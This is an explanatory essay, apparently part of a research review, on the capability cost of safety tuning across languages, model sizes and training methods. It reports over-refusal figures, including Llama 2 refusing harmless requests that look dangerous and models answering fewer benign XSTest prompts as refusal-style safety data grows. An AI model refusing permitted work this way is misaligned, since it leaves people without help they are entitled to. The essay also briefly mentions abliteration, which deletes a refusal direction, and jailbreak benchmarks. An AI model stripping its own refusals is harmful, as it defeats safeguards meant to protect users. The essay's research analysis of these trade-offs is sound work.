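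A capability score needs a safety score for the same language beside it, because a smaller tax can come with much less added protection. Suppose that safety tuning lowers an English exam score by 2 points and raises the refusal of harmful requests by 80 points, while in Swahili it lowers the exam score by 0.5 points and raises refusals by 10. The measured tax is four times smaller in Swahili, but each point of added refusals comes with a loss of 0.05 exam points, twice the 0.025 lost in English. These figures are invented, and the loss might not grow in proportion if the developers trained for more safety.

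Aziz and colleagues didn't test versions of the models from before safety tuning, and the developers' data wasn't necessarily English only. Their results therefore can't show how much English tuning protects other languages. Krasnodębska's team tested this more directly with its RefusEU dataset, and English refusals did carry over to other languages. Even in Slovenian, the 70B model's worst language, harmful answers fell from 73% to 20%. Ineffective tuning therefore can't explain the small capability loss in that experiment. But all twelve of its languages are European, and it's unclear whether refusals would carry over as well to Amharic or Khmer.

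In the low-resource languages, the models often answered harmful requests even when their activations distinguished those requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues took the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the high-resource languages and scored each low-resource prompt by how far its activation lay along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But all the scores were lower than in high-resource languages, so many harmful prompts fell short of the level at which the model refuses. Adding a multiple of the direction $v$ to the activation $h$, $h'=h+\lambda v$, restored many refusals, and low-resource prompts needed a larger $\lambda$.

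The team used this to build a fix that doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier, calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, determines whether to add the direction or remove it. In low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts widened from about 34 points to 54.5, and MMLU scores held up. So extending protection to a new language need not reduce capability much where the model already recognises the harm. The model still answered some prompts after the direction was added, and those may need training instead.

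Weak safety and weak language ability can also be hard to tell apart. Qwen-3-8B failed on 95% of the Swahili requests in MultiJail before self-distillation and 64% after off-policy self-distillation. After this training, only 7% of its answers were unsafe, while 57% were incoherent or irrelevant. According to Qin and colleagues, the model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a valid answer in Swahili.

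### Rewarding a model for thinking in one language

Reasoning models raise a further problem, because the chain of thought has a language too. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. For R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the company added a reward for consistency:

$$
r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}.
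$$

It simply added this to the reward for a correct answer. A correct solution with 90% of its reasoning in the target language would earn 1.9, and a wrong one entirely in that language would earn 1, leaving aside other rewards. Correctness seems to dominate. But DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and uses only their relative scores:

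$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.
$$

Training makes answer $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. With just those two answers, the scores are +1 and −1. If two answers are both correct, but one is entirely in the target language and the other is 90% in it, their rewards are 2.0 and 1.9. After the division, their scores are again +1 and −1. When all the attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, the language reward can therefore affect training as strongly as correctness does on other problems. If the model always fails a problem, training on it may only teach the model to write its wrong answers in one language.

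DeepSeek compared training with and without the reward and found that the reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. This is a fairly pure alignment tax, since the reward is meant to help readers and is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The scores for R1's development stages don't isolate this loss, because R1-Zero and the later versions also differ in their SFT data.

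The target language also matters. DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason and answer in English when asked in a language other than English or Chinese. It suspects that the base model gets better results by reasoning in those two languages because it was trained mainly on them. If so, forcing the model to reason in Latvian would worsen its results, much as *TLPO* found when it trained a model not to use English in Korean answers.

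RefusEU found something similar on its writing tasks. Its 8B models did better in lower-resource languages when a separate model translated the task into English and the answer back into the original language. The 70B models gained little. Part of the improvement in fluency came from the translation model, since it wrote the final text. Results on short writing tasks are also weak evidence about long mathematical problems.

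Languages other than English may also work. Qin and colleagues also ran their method on Qwen-3-8B with a teacher that reasoned in Chinese. On MGSM, the resulting models scored 76.0% with on-policy training and 75.4% with off-policy training, compared with 74.0% and 75.5% when the teacher reasoned in English. The method seems to depend on the model being strong in the language. That doesn't help a Swahili speaker who wants to check the model's reasoning, because they may not be able to read the languages it reasons best in.

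### The drop on Chinese SimpleQA

R1 also lost points on a test in Chinese, one of its two best languages. Its score on Chinese SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, fell from 66.9% to 63.7% during the last round of reinforcement learning, which included the safety rewards. Its score on SimpleQA, the English test on which the Chinese one is modelled, rose in the same round.

R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, DeepSeek attributed this to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after safety training, and wrote that R1 could score over 70% without that training. The later version added the scores for each stage, but its main text doesn't explain the drop.

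The other Chinese scores support the first explanation. In the same round, R1 rose from 86.4% to 91.8% on C-Eval, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.6% to 92.8% on CLUEWSC, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A general loss of Chinese ability would probably have lowered those scores too. But the last round also rewarded helpfulness and reasoning, and DeepSeek didn't publish the number of refusals, so R1 may have missed some answers because it no longer recalled the facts.

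## Do larger and newer models still pay?

Much of the case that large models avoid the alignment tax goes back to two Anthropic papers. Askell and colleagues tested a prompt that hurt small models' programming but helped the two largest models, and Bai and colleagues then found a similar pattern for RLHF. Both teams used models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the effect changed from a loss to a gain somewhere between 3 and 13 billion.

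InstructGPT, from the same period, doesn't fit that pattern. Its largest PPO version, with 175 billion parameters, lost more translation ability than the smaller ones did. So although the most capable models are now much larger, their size alone doesn't show that the tax has disappeared.

### Gains that a few examples could match

Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, three sets of science questions (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. RLHF lowered the small models' scores considerably. With zero-shot prompts, it raised the scores of the 13B and 52B models on every test except TriviaQA. With few-shot prompts, those two models scored about the same as before RLHF. Both Anthropic papers show scores by model size only in charts, so exact gains and losses aren't available.

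Zero-shot prompts favour the tuned model because a base model may not respond to a bare question with an answer. Suppose a base model has learned the answers to 70 of 100 questions but gives a usable reply to a bare question only 80% of the time. It will score about 56. If tuning reduces the 70 to 68 but makes every reply usable, the tuned model will score 68, and the zero-shot comparison will show a gain of 12 points. If a few solved examples are enough to make every reply from the base model usable, the few-shot comparison will show a loss of 2 points. The few-shot results in Bai's paper are therefore the better guide to ability, and they suggest that RLHF neither lowered nor raised the large models' ability on average.

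The experiment also gave the small models a harder task. People had compared answers written mainly by 52B models, so the reward model was trained on few answers like those of a small model. The researchers raised this as a possible reason for the small models' losses. Every model also began RLHF from a version trained to imitate a 52B model's probabilities. If the drift account is right, a small model would have to move further from its earlier behaviour to imitate the 52B model, and would forget more.

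That starting version came from context distillation, a method that Askell's team introduced to build a prompt's effect into the weights. Simply training on the prompt's text would teach the wrong lesson. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list learns to expect lists that start at 1. Context distillation instead trains a model without the prompt to match the probabilities of the original model with it:

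$$
L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).
$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $p_\theta$ those of the model in training. On Lambada, the distilled models did slightly worse than the originals, and the drop in performance didn't clearly shrink with size. So even the earlier of the two papers shows a small alignment tax in large models too.

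Both teams suggested that large models do better because they forget less when they learn something new. Shenfeld's experiments provide little support for this, since the larger Qwen models also lost old skills. Young's theory predicts that size will reduce the tax on only some skills.

Differences in the tests can't fully explain why InstructGPT lost more than Anthropic's large models. Both sets of tests included HellaSwag, where zero-shot accuracy fell after PPO in the 175B InstructGPT model but rose after RLHF in Anthropic's 52B model. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI fine-tuned its model on written answers (SFT) before PPO. The two companies also used different prompts and reward models. Any of these differences could matter more than size.

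### GPT-4's exams and its confidence

A year later, OpenAI made a cleaner comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of a range of school and professional exams. Each prompt included solved questions with explanations, which showed the base model what kind of answer to give. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

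This is good evidence that tuning did not broadly damage GPT-4's knowledge or its ability to answer exam questions. The average could still combine gains on some exams with losses on others, and the comparison doesn't cover essays, programs or translations. It also measures all of GPT-4's tuning at once, so a gain from other tuning could offset a loss from safety tuning.

The same report does describe one clear loss. Before tuning, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, meaning that when it gave an answer a probability of 80%, that answer was right about 80% of the time. Tuning made this match much worse. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

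$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.
$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Its accuracy is 70% in the first group, 20 points below its confidence, and 60% in the second, equal to its confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. An exam score would include only the number of correct answers, 66, so it could not show that a model had become overconfident.

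A doctor deciding which of a model's answers to double-check would notice the loss of calibration. But at least some of the lost information was still available in another form. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words or numbers was much better calibrated than its token probabilities.

Preference tuning doesn't always worsen the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares SFT models with the same models after PPO. In Llama-3-8B, PPO reduced the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.068 on science questions and from 0.208 to 0.173 on a common-sense test. In Mistral-7B, it raised the error slightly on both, from 0.095 to 0.097 and from 0.163 to 0.177. A version of PPO that adjusts the reward according to the model's stated confidence cut Llama's error on the common-sense test to 0.046, with slightly higher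 accuracy than ordinary PPO. These comparisons start from SFT models, while OpenAI's started from a pretrained one, so SFT may have caused part of GPT-4's loss of calibration.

### Adding more safety data

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta varied the amount of safety data while developing its open chat model. Meta trained separate models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the models became much safer, and their average helpfulness score stayed the same.

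However, the helpfulness score came from Meta's own reward model, trained to predict which answers people like, so a confident, well-written solution with a wrong digit could score well. Meta did not use exams, mathematics problems or coding tests for this comparison. The flat line therefore shows that answers remained appealing, but doesn't establish that the model kept all its skills. Meta also tested no mix with more than one safety example for every nine helpfulness examples, and suggested that the large amount of helpfulness data kept the score steady.

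Unnecessary refusals increased, but even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless requests that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which describes a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, suggests that the wording of the safety examples matters as much as their number. When the safety answers simply stated a refusal, the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 48% after 256 examples to 32% after 512, 24% after 1,024 and 16% after 2,048. When the answers explained what was wrong with the request without stating a refusal, the share stayed between 71% and 75% with up to 1,024 examples. With either kind of answer, the model complied with no more than 3% of the harmful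 requests in the standard AdvBench set.

Size affects how much safety data a model needs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had to give its 8B models a larger share of safety data than its 70B models to make them comparably safe. Two models trained on the same data may therefore differ in safety. To be as safe as the larger model, the smaller one would need more safety training, which might widen the gap between how much capability each loses.

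### Newer measurements across sizes

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) trained Qwen2.5 base models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, until they met a fixed safety target. One target was to choose false answers on TruthfulQA no more than 10% of the time. Another was to choose risky answers, such as ones that favour seeking power, no more than 5% of the time. A run counted as successful only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

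The smallest model lost capability during training and succeeded in only one of six runs. Larger models needed fewer examples. In Canale's fitted curves, the number of examples needed was proportional to $N^{-1.05}$ for false answers and $N^{-0.52}$ for risky ones, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would need about one eleventh as many examples for false answers and less than a third as many for risky ones.

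Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the 10% target for false answers partly because they started closer to it. Before training, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%. Canale also measured how many examples each model needed to halve its own starting rate. A model ten times larger needed between a third and a half as many examples to do this, whereas the same method gave about an eighth as many for the 10% target.

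These results support the early finding that very small models lose more capability. They don't show how the tax changes among larger models, because Canale used MMLU as a pass/fail test and didn't use it to measure how much each model lost. A 7B model that lost 1.9 points and a 72B model that lost nothing would both pass. He also trained small add-on weights, which is much lighter tuning than a commercial assistant receives, and tested the models only on questions with two possible answers.

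In creative writing, size seems to help less consistently. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave models the opening of a short story from the *New Yorker* and had them write the next sentence. Sui then measured how surprising the model found the author's real sentence compared with its own, using the average negative log-probability of each token. A ratio of 2 means that the author's sentence was twice as surprising. The ratio usually rises when tuning makes a model's own writing more predictable. The last column is calculated from Sui's median ratios:

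| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | +38% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | +13% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | +8% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | +50% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | +39% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | +76% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | +53% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | +55% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | −2% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | −2% |

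Sui concludes that larger models lose less within each family. That is clear for OLMo-2, but Gemma's change was no smaller at 27B than at 12B. The differences between families are larger than the effect of size. Tuning barely changed the 8B Llama model but raised the ratio of OLMo-3 32B by 39%. The newer OLMo-3 also did no better than OLMo-2, changing more at both sizes they share.

It is debatable whether this is a loss of capability. Sui calls it an alignment tax, and less predictable passages tended to get higher marks from a model trained on expert judgements of writing. But the correlations were only around 0.1, and a reader may well prefer a plain sentence to a surprising one. The comparison also covers every training stage between the base and tuned versions, including SFT.

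Some developers may do part of the alignment work during pretraining instead of through separate tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* describes adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data to improve a model's later behaviour, and reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities". For a fair baseline, researchers have to pretrain a second model without the added documents, because no checkpoint exists from before the alignment training. This is very expensive for a large model.

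### Comparing with a helpful-only version

To measure how much safety tuning reduces a finished assistant's capability, a developer can compare it with a "helpful-only" version, which goes through the same preference tuning without the safety part. A base model is a poor comparison, because gains from helpfulness tuning could hide a loss from safety tuning.

Bai and colleagues trained one model to be only helpful and another to be both helpful and harmless. The helpful-only model was much easier to provoke into harmful answers. When people compared each model's answers with those of professional writers, they preferred the helpful and harmless model's 56% of the time and the helpful-only model's 51% of the time. Safety training therefore didn't obviously make the answers less appealing. But this order didn't match the team's other rankings, and the writers' prompts were mostly easy. The comparison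 also measured what people liked, not how well either model could do mathematics or write code.

DeepSeek's scores for R1's development stages cover mathematics and code, but they can't isolate the effect of the safety rewards, which were introduced in the same round as other rewards. OpenAI's exam comparison for GPT-4 doesn't isolate safety tuning either. Meta's test does isolate the safety data, but it didn't measure capability. Outsiders can't compare a closed model's capability before and after safety tuning, because only the developer has the earlier checkpoints.

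### More useful or more able?

Some people argue that the tax is now negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that all the leading laboratories adopted RLHF, probably because it improved their products rather than because they were worried about dangerous AI. Companies will use a safety method without pressure if it also makes the product better. The post suggests that some methods can improve the whole range of available trade-offs, so a developer can make a model both safer and more capable than before, even if the last bit of safety still reduces performance somewhat.

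This is a good argument about incentives, since few customers would go back to a base model, but it isn't evidence that a tuned model knows more or reasons better. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even though it was worse at translation, and on Anthropic's coding test a prompt alone helped slightly more than RLHF. In both cases the tuning made existing abilities easier to use, which can be very useful even if it slightly weakens some of them.

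One reader replied to the post that RLHF usually teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the benefit may come entirely from the helpfulness training. The reader expected a model rewarded only for helpful answers to do better still, since users often complain about refusals. The authors answered that calling a refusal a lack of capability was a stretch, and that most of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model had nothing to do with refusals. Both points can be true, because RLHF as a whole can improve a product while its safety part makes the product slightly worse than it could have been.

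Another reader distinguished alignment's effect on today's products from the difficulty of building a safe transformative AI, one powerful enough to change society profoundly. Alignment work could make current models more useful on average even if a safe transformative AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. This second point returns to Yudkowsky's original claim about development time, which benchmark scores can't confirm or refute.

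### Comparing models from different companies

Public rankings don't show how much capability a model lost to safety tuning, because they include only scores from after tuning. Some models are both safer and more capable than their rivals, but they may still have lost more. Suppose that safety tuning lowers Company A's model from 93% to 90% on an exam and Company B's model from 81% to 80%. If A's model also refuses more harmful requests, the safer model leads by ten points, even though it lost three points to tuning and B's lost only one. A's model leads because it scored higher before tuning, and that score depends on the company's data, computing power and skill at pretraining.

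Safety scores can also rise simply because a model is more capable. Canale cites research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability and the computing used in training. A stronger model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request, or at choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA, without extra safety tuning. Safety and capability could therefore rise together across many models even if safety tuning made each model less capable.

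Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences. *aiXamine* (2026) found that scores rose almost linearly with size up to about 4 billion parameters within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It also compared models that shared an architecture but were tuned differently. One with heavy safety tuning was closer to Claude 4.5 than to Llama or Qwen in its balance of safety and usefulness. *aiXamine* concluded that tuning determines this balance more than size does. But two companies that tune the same base model usually also use different data for mathematics, coding and conversation, so a difference in capability between their models may be unrelated to safety.

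## Is the cost inherent, or does it depend on the method?

Suppose that two training methods make a model equally safe, but only one of them lowers its mathematics score. The loss then comes from the method, not from safety itself. Let $C_0$ be the model's capability before tuning and $C_m(s)$ its capability once method $m$ has brought it to safety level $s$. The inherent tax at that level is what the best possible method would still lose:

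$$
T^*(s)=\min_m\big[\,C_0-C_m(s)\,\big].
$$

Experiments can only set an upper limit on the inherent tax, because nobody can try every method. If a model loses five points under one method, the inherent tax is at most five points, and a better method might lose fewer. Methods also have to be compared at the same level of safety, because a method can preserve capability by hardly changing the model.

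### Averaging the weights

Mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training had already recovered much of that model's lost capability. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for a remedy that needed no pretraining text. They ran SFT on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, followed by ten rounds of preference tuning. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those best answers. As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so testing only common sense and stopping early would have shown a gain.

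The remedy that worked best was to average each weight's values from before and after preference tuning:

$$
\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}.
$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a weight that tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4, with no further training. A rough calculation shows why this averaging might help. Suppose damage to old skills grows with the square of the distance from the original weights $\theta_0$, and the missing reward grows with the square of the distance from the tuned weights $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$. Halfway between them, the model has a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the reward gain.

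Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping and penalties on weight changes, and a much better one than a KL penalty. Mixing in pretraining text beat averaging only on reading comprehension, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. That text was still well under 1% of the model's original pretraining data, so the mix probably contained few examples of many skills.

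The best ratio differed by layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, the reward and the other scores both improved. They attribute this to early layers doing work that every task needs, such as representing words. Two versions of a layer may rely on different clues to the same thing, and an averaged layer can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. Later layers are more specialised, so they share less across tasks. The team proved a version of this only for a classifier much simpler than a language model.

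They then gave the early, middle and late layers separate ratios, keeping the mean ratio fixed and choosing the combination most likely to produce the tuned model's high-scoring answers. This worked better than using a single ratio. Splitting the model into six or nine parts did slightly worse than three, probably because the extra freedom let the ratios fit the reward too closely.

When applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a model tuned with DPO, the method raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2 BLEU, so some of the model's tax was avoidable. Its win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%, although a change that small could be due to chance. The comparison omits the SFT checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much of the tax remained, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not eliminate it. They did not test mathematics or code.

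The paper recommends $\alpha=0.2$ and reports no loss of alignment at that setting. But by its formula, the model keeps only a fifth of the change from preference tuning, and the rough calculation above would leave it with 36% of the reward gain. The recommended setting therefore needs checking before anyone uses it.

### Removing the part of a step that interferes

Averaging shrinks every change, useful or harmful. Sun and colleagues instead try to remove only the harmful part of each safety training step. They compute the direction in which the model's loss on general data changes fastest, then subtract the part of the step that lies along it. Abliteration uses the same arithmetic to delete the refusal direction from a model's activations.

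If $d=(2,1)$ and $u=(0.6,0.8)$, then $d\cdot u=2$ and the corrected step is $d'=(2,1)-2\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.8,-0.6)$. Its product with $u$ is zero, so a small enough step leaves the general loss unchanged. The step still makes the model safer, because $d\cdot d'=1$ is positive. But $d\cdot d=5$, so safety improves only a fifth as fast as it would with $d$.

Sun's team used two such directions, one from 200 helpful answers and one from 200 truthful ones. They recomputed both every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT, since the directions shift as the weights change. The following percentages are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT and then DPO on safety data. StrongReject measures resistance to two jailbreaks, and WildChat gives the share of toxic requests from real users that the model refused:

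| Version | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 34.2 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary tuning | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 31.0 | 72.1 |
| Weights averaged | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 31.1 | 72.9 |
| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 70.9 |
| Low-rank tuning | 100.0 | 69.9 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 64.8 |
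| Projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 31.3 | 70.6 |

Projection made the model about as safe as ordinary tuning did, but the model lost only 0.4 points on IFEval instead of 12.4, so nearly all of that loss was avoidable. However, MMLU fell 1.5 points further with projection than with ordinary tuning. Averaging the weights and mixing in general data also reduced the IFEval loss somewhat, but both gave up a large part of the safety gain, so their results are not fair comparisons.

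The result for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is less clear. Projection cut the IFEval loss from 24 points to 9.6, but it also lowered the refusal rate on the WildChat requests from 59.4% to 45.8%. Some of the recovered capability may reflect weaker safety tuning.

Sun and colleagues report that projection raised Qwen's average gain over ten tests from 34.0% to 42.7%. That figure averages percentage changes, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. About 7.5 of the 8.7 points come from SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%.

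Projection after SFT raised Qwen's score on the math benchmark GSM8K from 89.6% to 90.8%. The paper gives no score from before safety tuning, so this gain doesn't show that safety tuning had lowered the score. The paper includes no coding test.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested both mathematics and code in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method, NSPO, applies a similar projection to the inputs of each layer. A weight matrix $W$ turns an input $k$ into an output $Wk$. If training changes $W$ by $\Delta$, the output changes by $\Delta k$, so the aim is to keep $\Delta k=0$ for every input that general tasks produce.

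The team ran 1,000 common-sense, mathematics and coding examples through the model and recorded the inputs to each matrix. They then let training change each matrix only along directions that these inputs hardly use. With the same numbers as in the earlier example, let $(2,1)$ be one row of $\Delta$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ an input from a mathematics problem. The original row would change the output by 2, while the corrected row, $(0.8,-0.6)$, does not change it. If a harmful request produces the input $(1,0)$, the corrected row still changes that output by 0.8, so the model can learn to respond differently.

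For the safety training itself, the model wrote its own answers, a safety classifier scored them, and GRPO made the safer ones more likely. The table compares NSPO with DPO on safety labels and with W-DOOR, a method that trains on safe answers and pushes down harmful ones. The first two columns of scores give the percentage of harmful answers, so lower is better. The rest give accuracy in per cent:

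| Model and method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 27.6 | 13.4 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 5.7 | 14.8 | 62.6 | 22.9 | 10.7 | 57.8 |
| W-DOOR | 2.8 | 30.5 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 27.1 | 13.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 24.1 | 71.7 |
| DPO | 18.3 | 40.9 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 26.1 | 71.4 |
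| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 | 22.2 | 70.3 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 71.7 |

NSPO made both models much safer and lowered these mathematics and coding scores by at most half a point. W-DOOR on Qwen was the closest match to NSPO in safety, but it halved the MATH score, which NSPO left intact. On Llama, DPO was about as safe as NSPO on SORRY-Bench but lost almost 13 points on GSM8K.

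But the DPO baseline was probably not well tuned. The paper lists its $\beta$ as 0.001, whereas Lin and colleagues note that DPO's creators recommend 0.1 to 0.5. With such a small value, training does little to keep the model close to its starting point. The same recipe also barely changed Qwen's safety, another sign that it was a poor baseline.

A better test keeps the safety reward and removes only the projection. Without the projection or a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but considerably reduced their general capability, even though it trained on-policy. Adding a KL penalty protected capability but lost much of the safety. This is good evidence that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. But the team tried only one penalty strength, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A better-chosen penalty might have come closer to the results with projection.

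Over-refusal could also hide in these results. None of Niu's fourteen benchmarks measures it, and Sun's team used only the harmful half of XSTest.

### Changing fewer weights

Another approach limits how many weights training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a matrix $W$ and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$
W'=W+BA.
$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, training adjusts 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

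Low-rank tuning preserved reasoning in the earlier study of LoRA for reasoning models, but it did the most damage of any method in Sun's experiment. Qwen's IFEval score fell to 29.4%, compared with 51.9% after ordinary tuning. The low-rank version used a learning rate a hundred times higher than ordinary tuning did, which is common for LoRA but may have been too high for this data. Evidently, training a small number of weights can still change a model's behaviour a great deal.

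Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, choose which weights to train by testing the model's attention heads. These are small units inside each layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. For every head, the team compared the training direction for refusing harmful requests with the one for answering MMLU questions. They also switched the head off to see how much MMLU accuracy and refusals changed. They combined the results into a conflict score:

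$$
C(h)=\frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},g_{\text{util}})}{2}\;e^{\,H_{\text{util}}-H_{\text{safe}}}.
$$

The vectors $g$ are the two training gradients for head $h$. $H_{\text{util}}$ and $H_{\text{safe}}$ are the head's ranks, from 0 to 1, for how much switching it off affected MMLU and refusals, respectively. A head with a cosine of −0.6 and ranks of 0.9 and 0.3 scores $0.8\times e^{0.6}$, or about 1.46. A head with a cosine of 0.2 and ranks of 0.3 and 0.9 scores about 0.22, and the lower score makes it a better place to train safety.

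The researchers then trained only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. They also tried PCGrad, which subtracts the part of a safety step that opposes the step for general ability. All figures below are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and safety is an average of three tests:

| Heads trained | Safety | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 87.4 | 44.4 | 59.4 |
| All | 90.6 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 46.3 |
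| Random quarter | 94.4 | 75.7 | 39.7 | 52.6 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 91.8 | 68.8 | 42.9 | 48.5 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 92.6 | 77.2 | 43.0 | 55.7 |
| All, with PCGrad | 89.8 | 71.0 | 41.6 | 57.9 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, with PCGrad | 89.7 | 82.2 | 44.5 | 60.2 |

The two PCGrad versions and ordinary training on all heads scored within one point of each other on safety. On GSM8K, the PCGrad versions lost 5.2 and 16.4 points, while ordinary training lost 66.6. At least 61 of the 66.6 points lost with ordinary training were therefore avoidable.

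The choice of heads explains only part of this. Training a random quarter of the heads preserved GSM8K accuracy almost as well as training the lowest-conflict quarter, and the resulting model was slightly safer. The choice mattered much more for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 83.8% on GSM8K after training the lowest-conflict heads and 36.2% after training the highest-conflict ones. Even the better result was about seven points below its 91.0% score before tuning. For Mistral-7B, both choices reduced the score from 27.8% to about 19%.

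The improvement also looks larger than it would in a well-run project because the baseline was very poor. Training on all heads was a form of LoRA, limited to the matrices that form each head's queries. In the examples Cai and colleagues print, the resulting model skipped its working or refused an ordinary word problem. Asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, it gave only the answer 66, while the selectively tuned model worked through the steps to 81. Much of the recovered score probably came from the model showing its work again rather than from relearning arithmetic.

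### Training safety and reasoning together

*SAVeR²* trains reasoning models on safety, mathematics and code in the same run. On a harmful request, the model can earn four rewards: for assessing the request's danger in its chain of thought, for keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, for making the two consistent, and for offering safe advice. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but another language model assigns them, using guidelines written for each request. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run the code.

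Like PCGrad, the method corrects a safety step only when it conflicts with the step for reasoning. When the two agree, the safety step also improves reasoning, so the method leaves it unchanged. Sun's projection would remove the helpful part of the step along with any harmful part. Both corrections protect capability only to a first approximation, so small errors can build up over thousands of steps.

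*SAVeR²* reports better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals with no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. But the extra mathematics and coding practice could hide a tax, as it could have in the last round of DeepSeek-R1's training. The paper's derivation compares each step with a step of reasoning training alone, but its overall definition of the tax uses the original model as the baseline and counts any improvement as zero tax.

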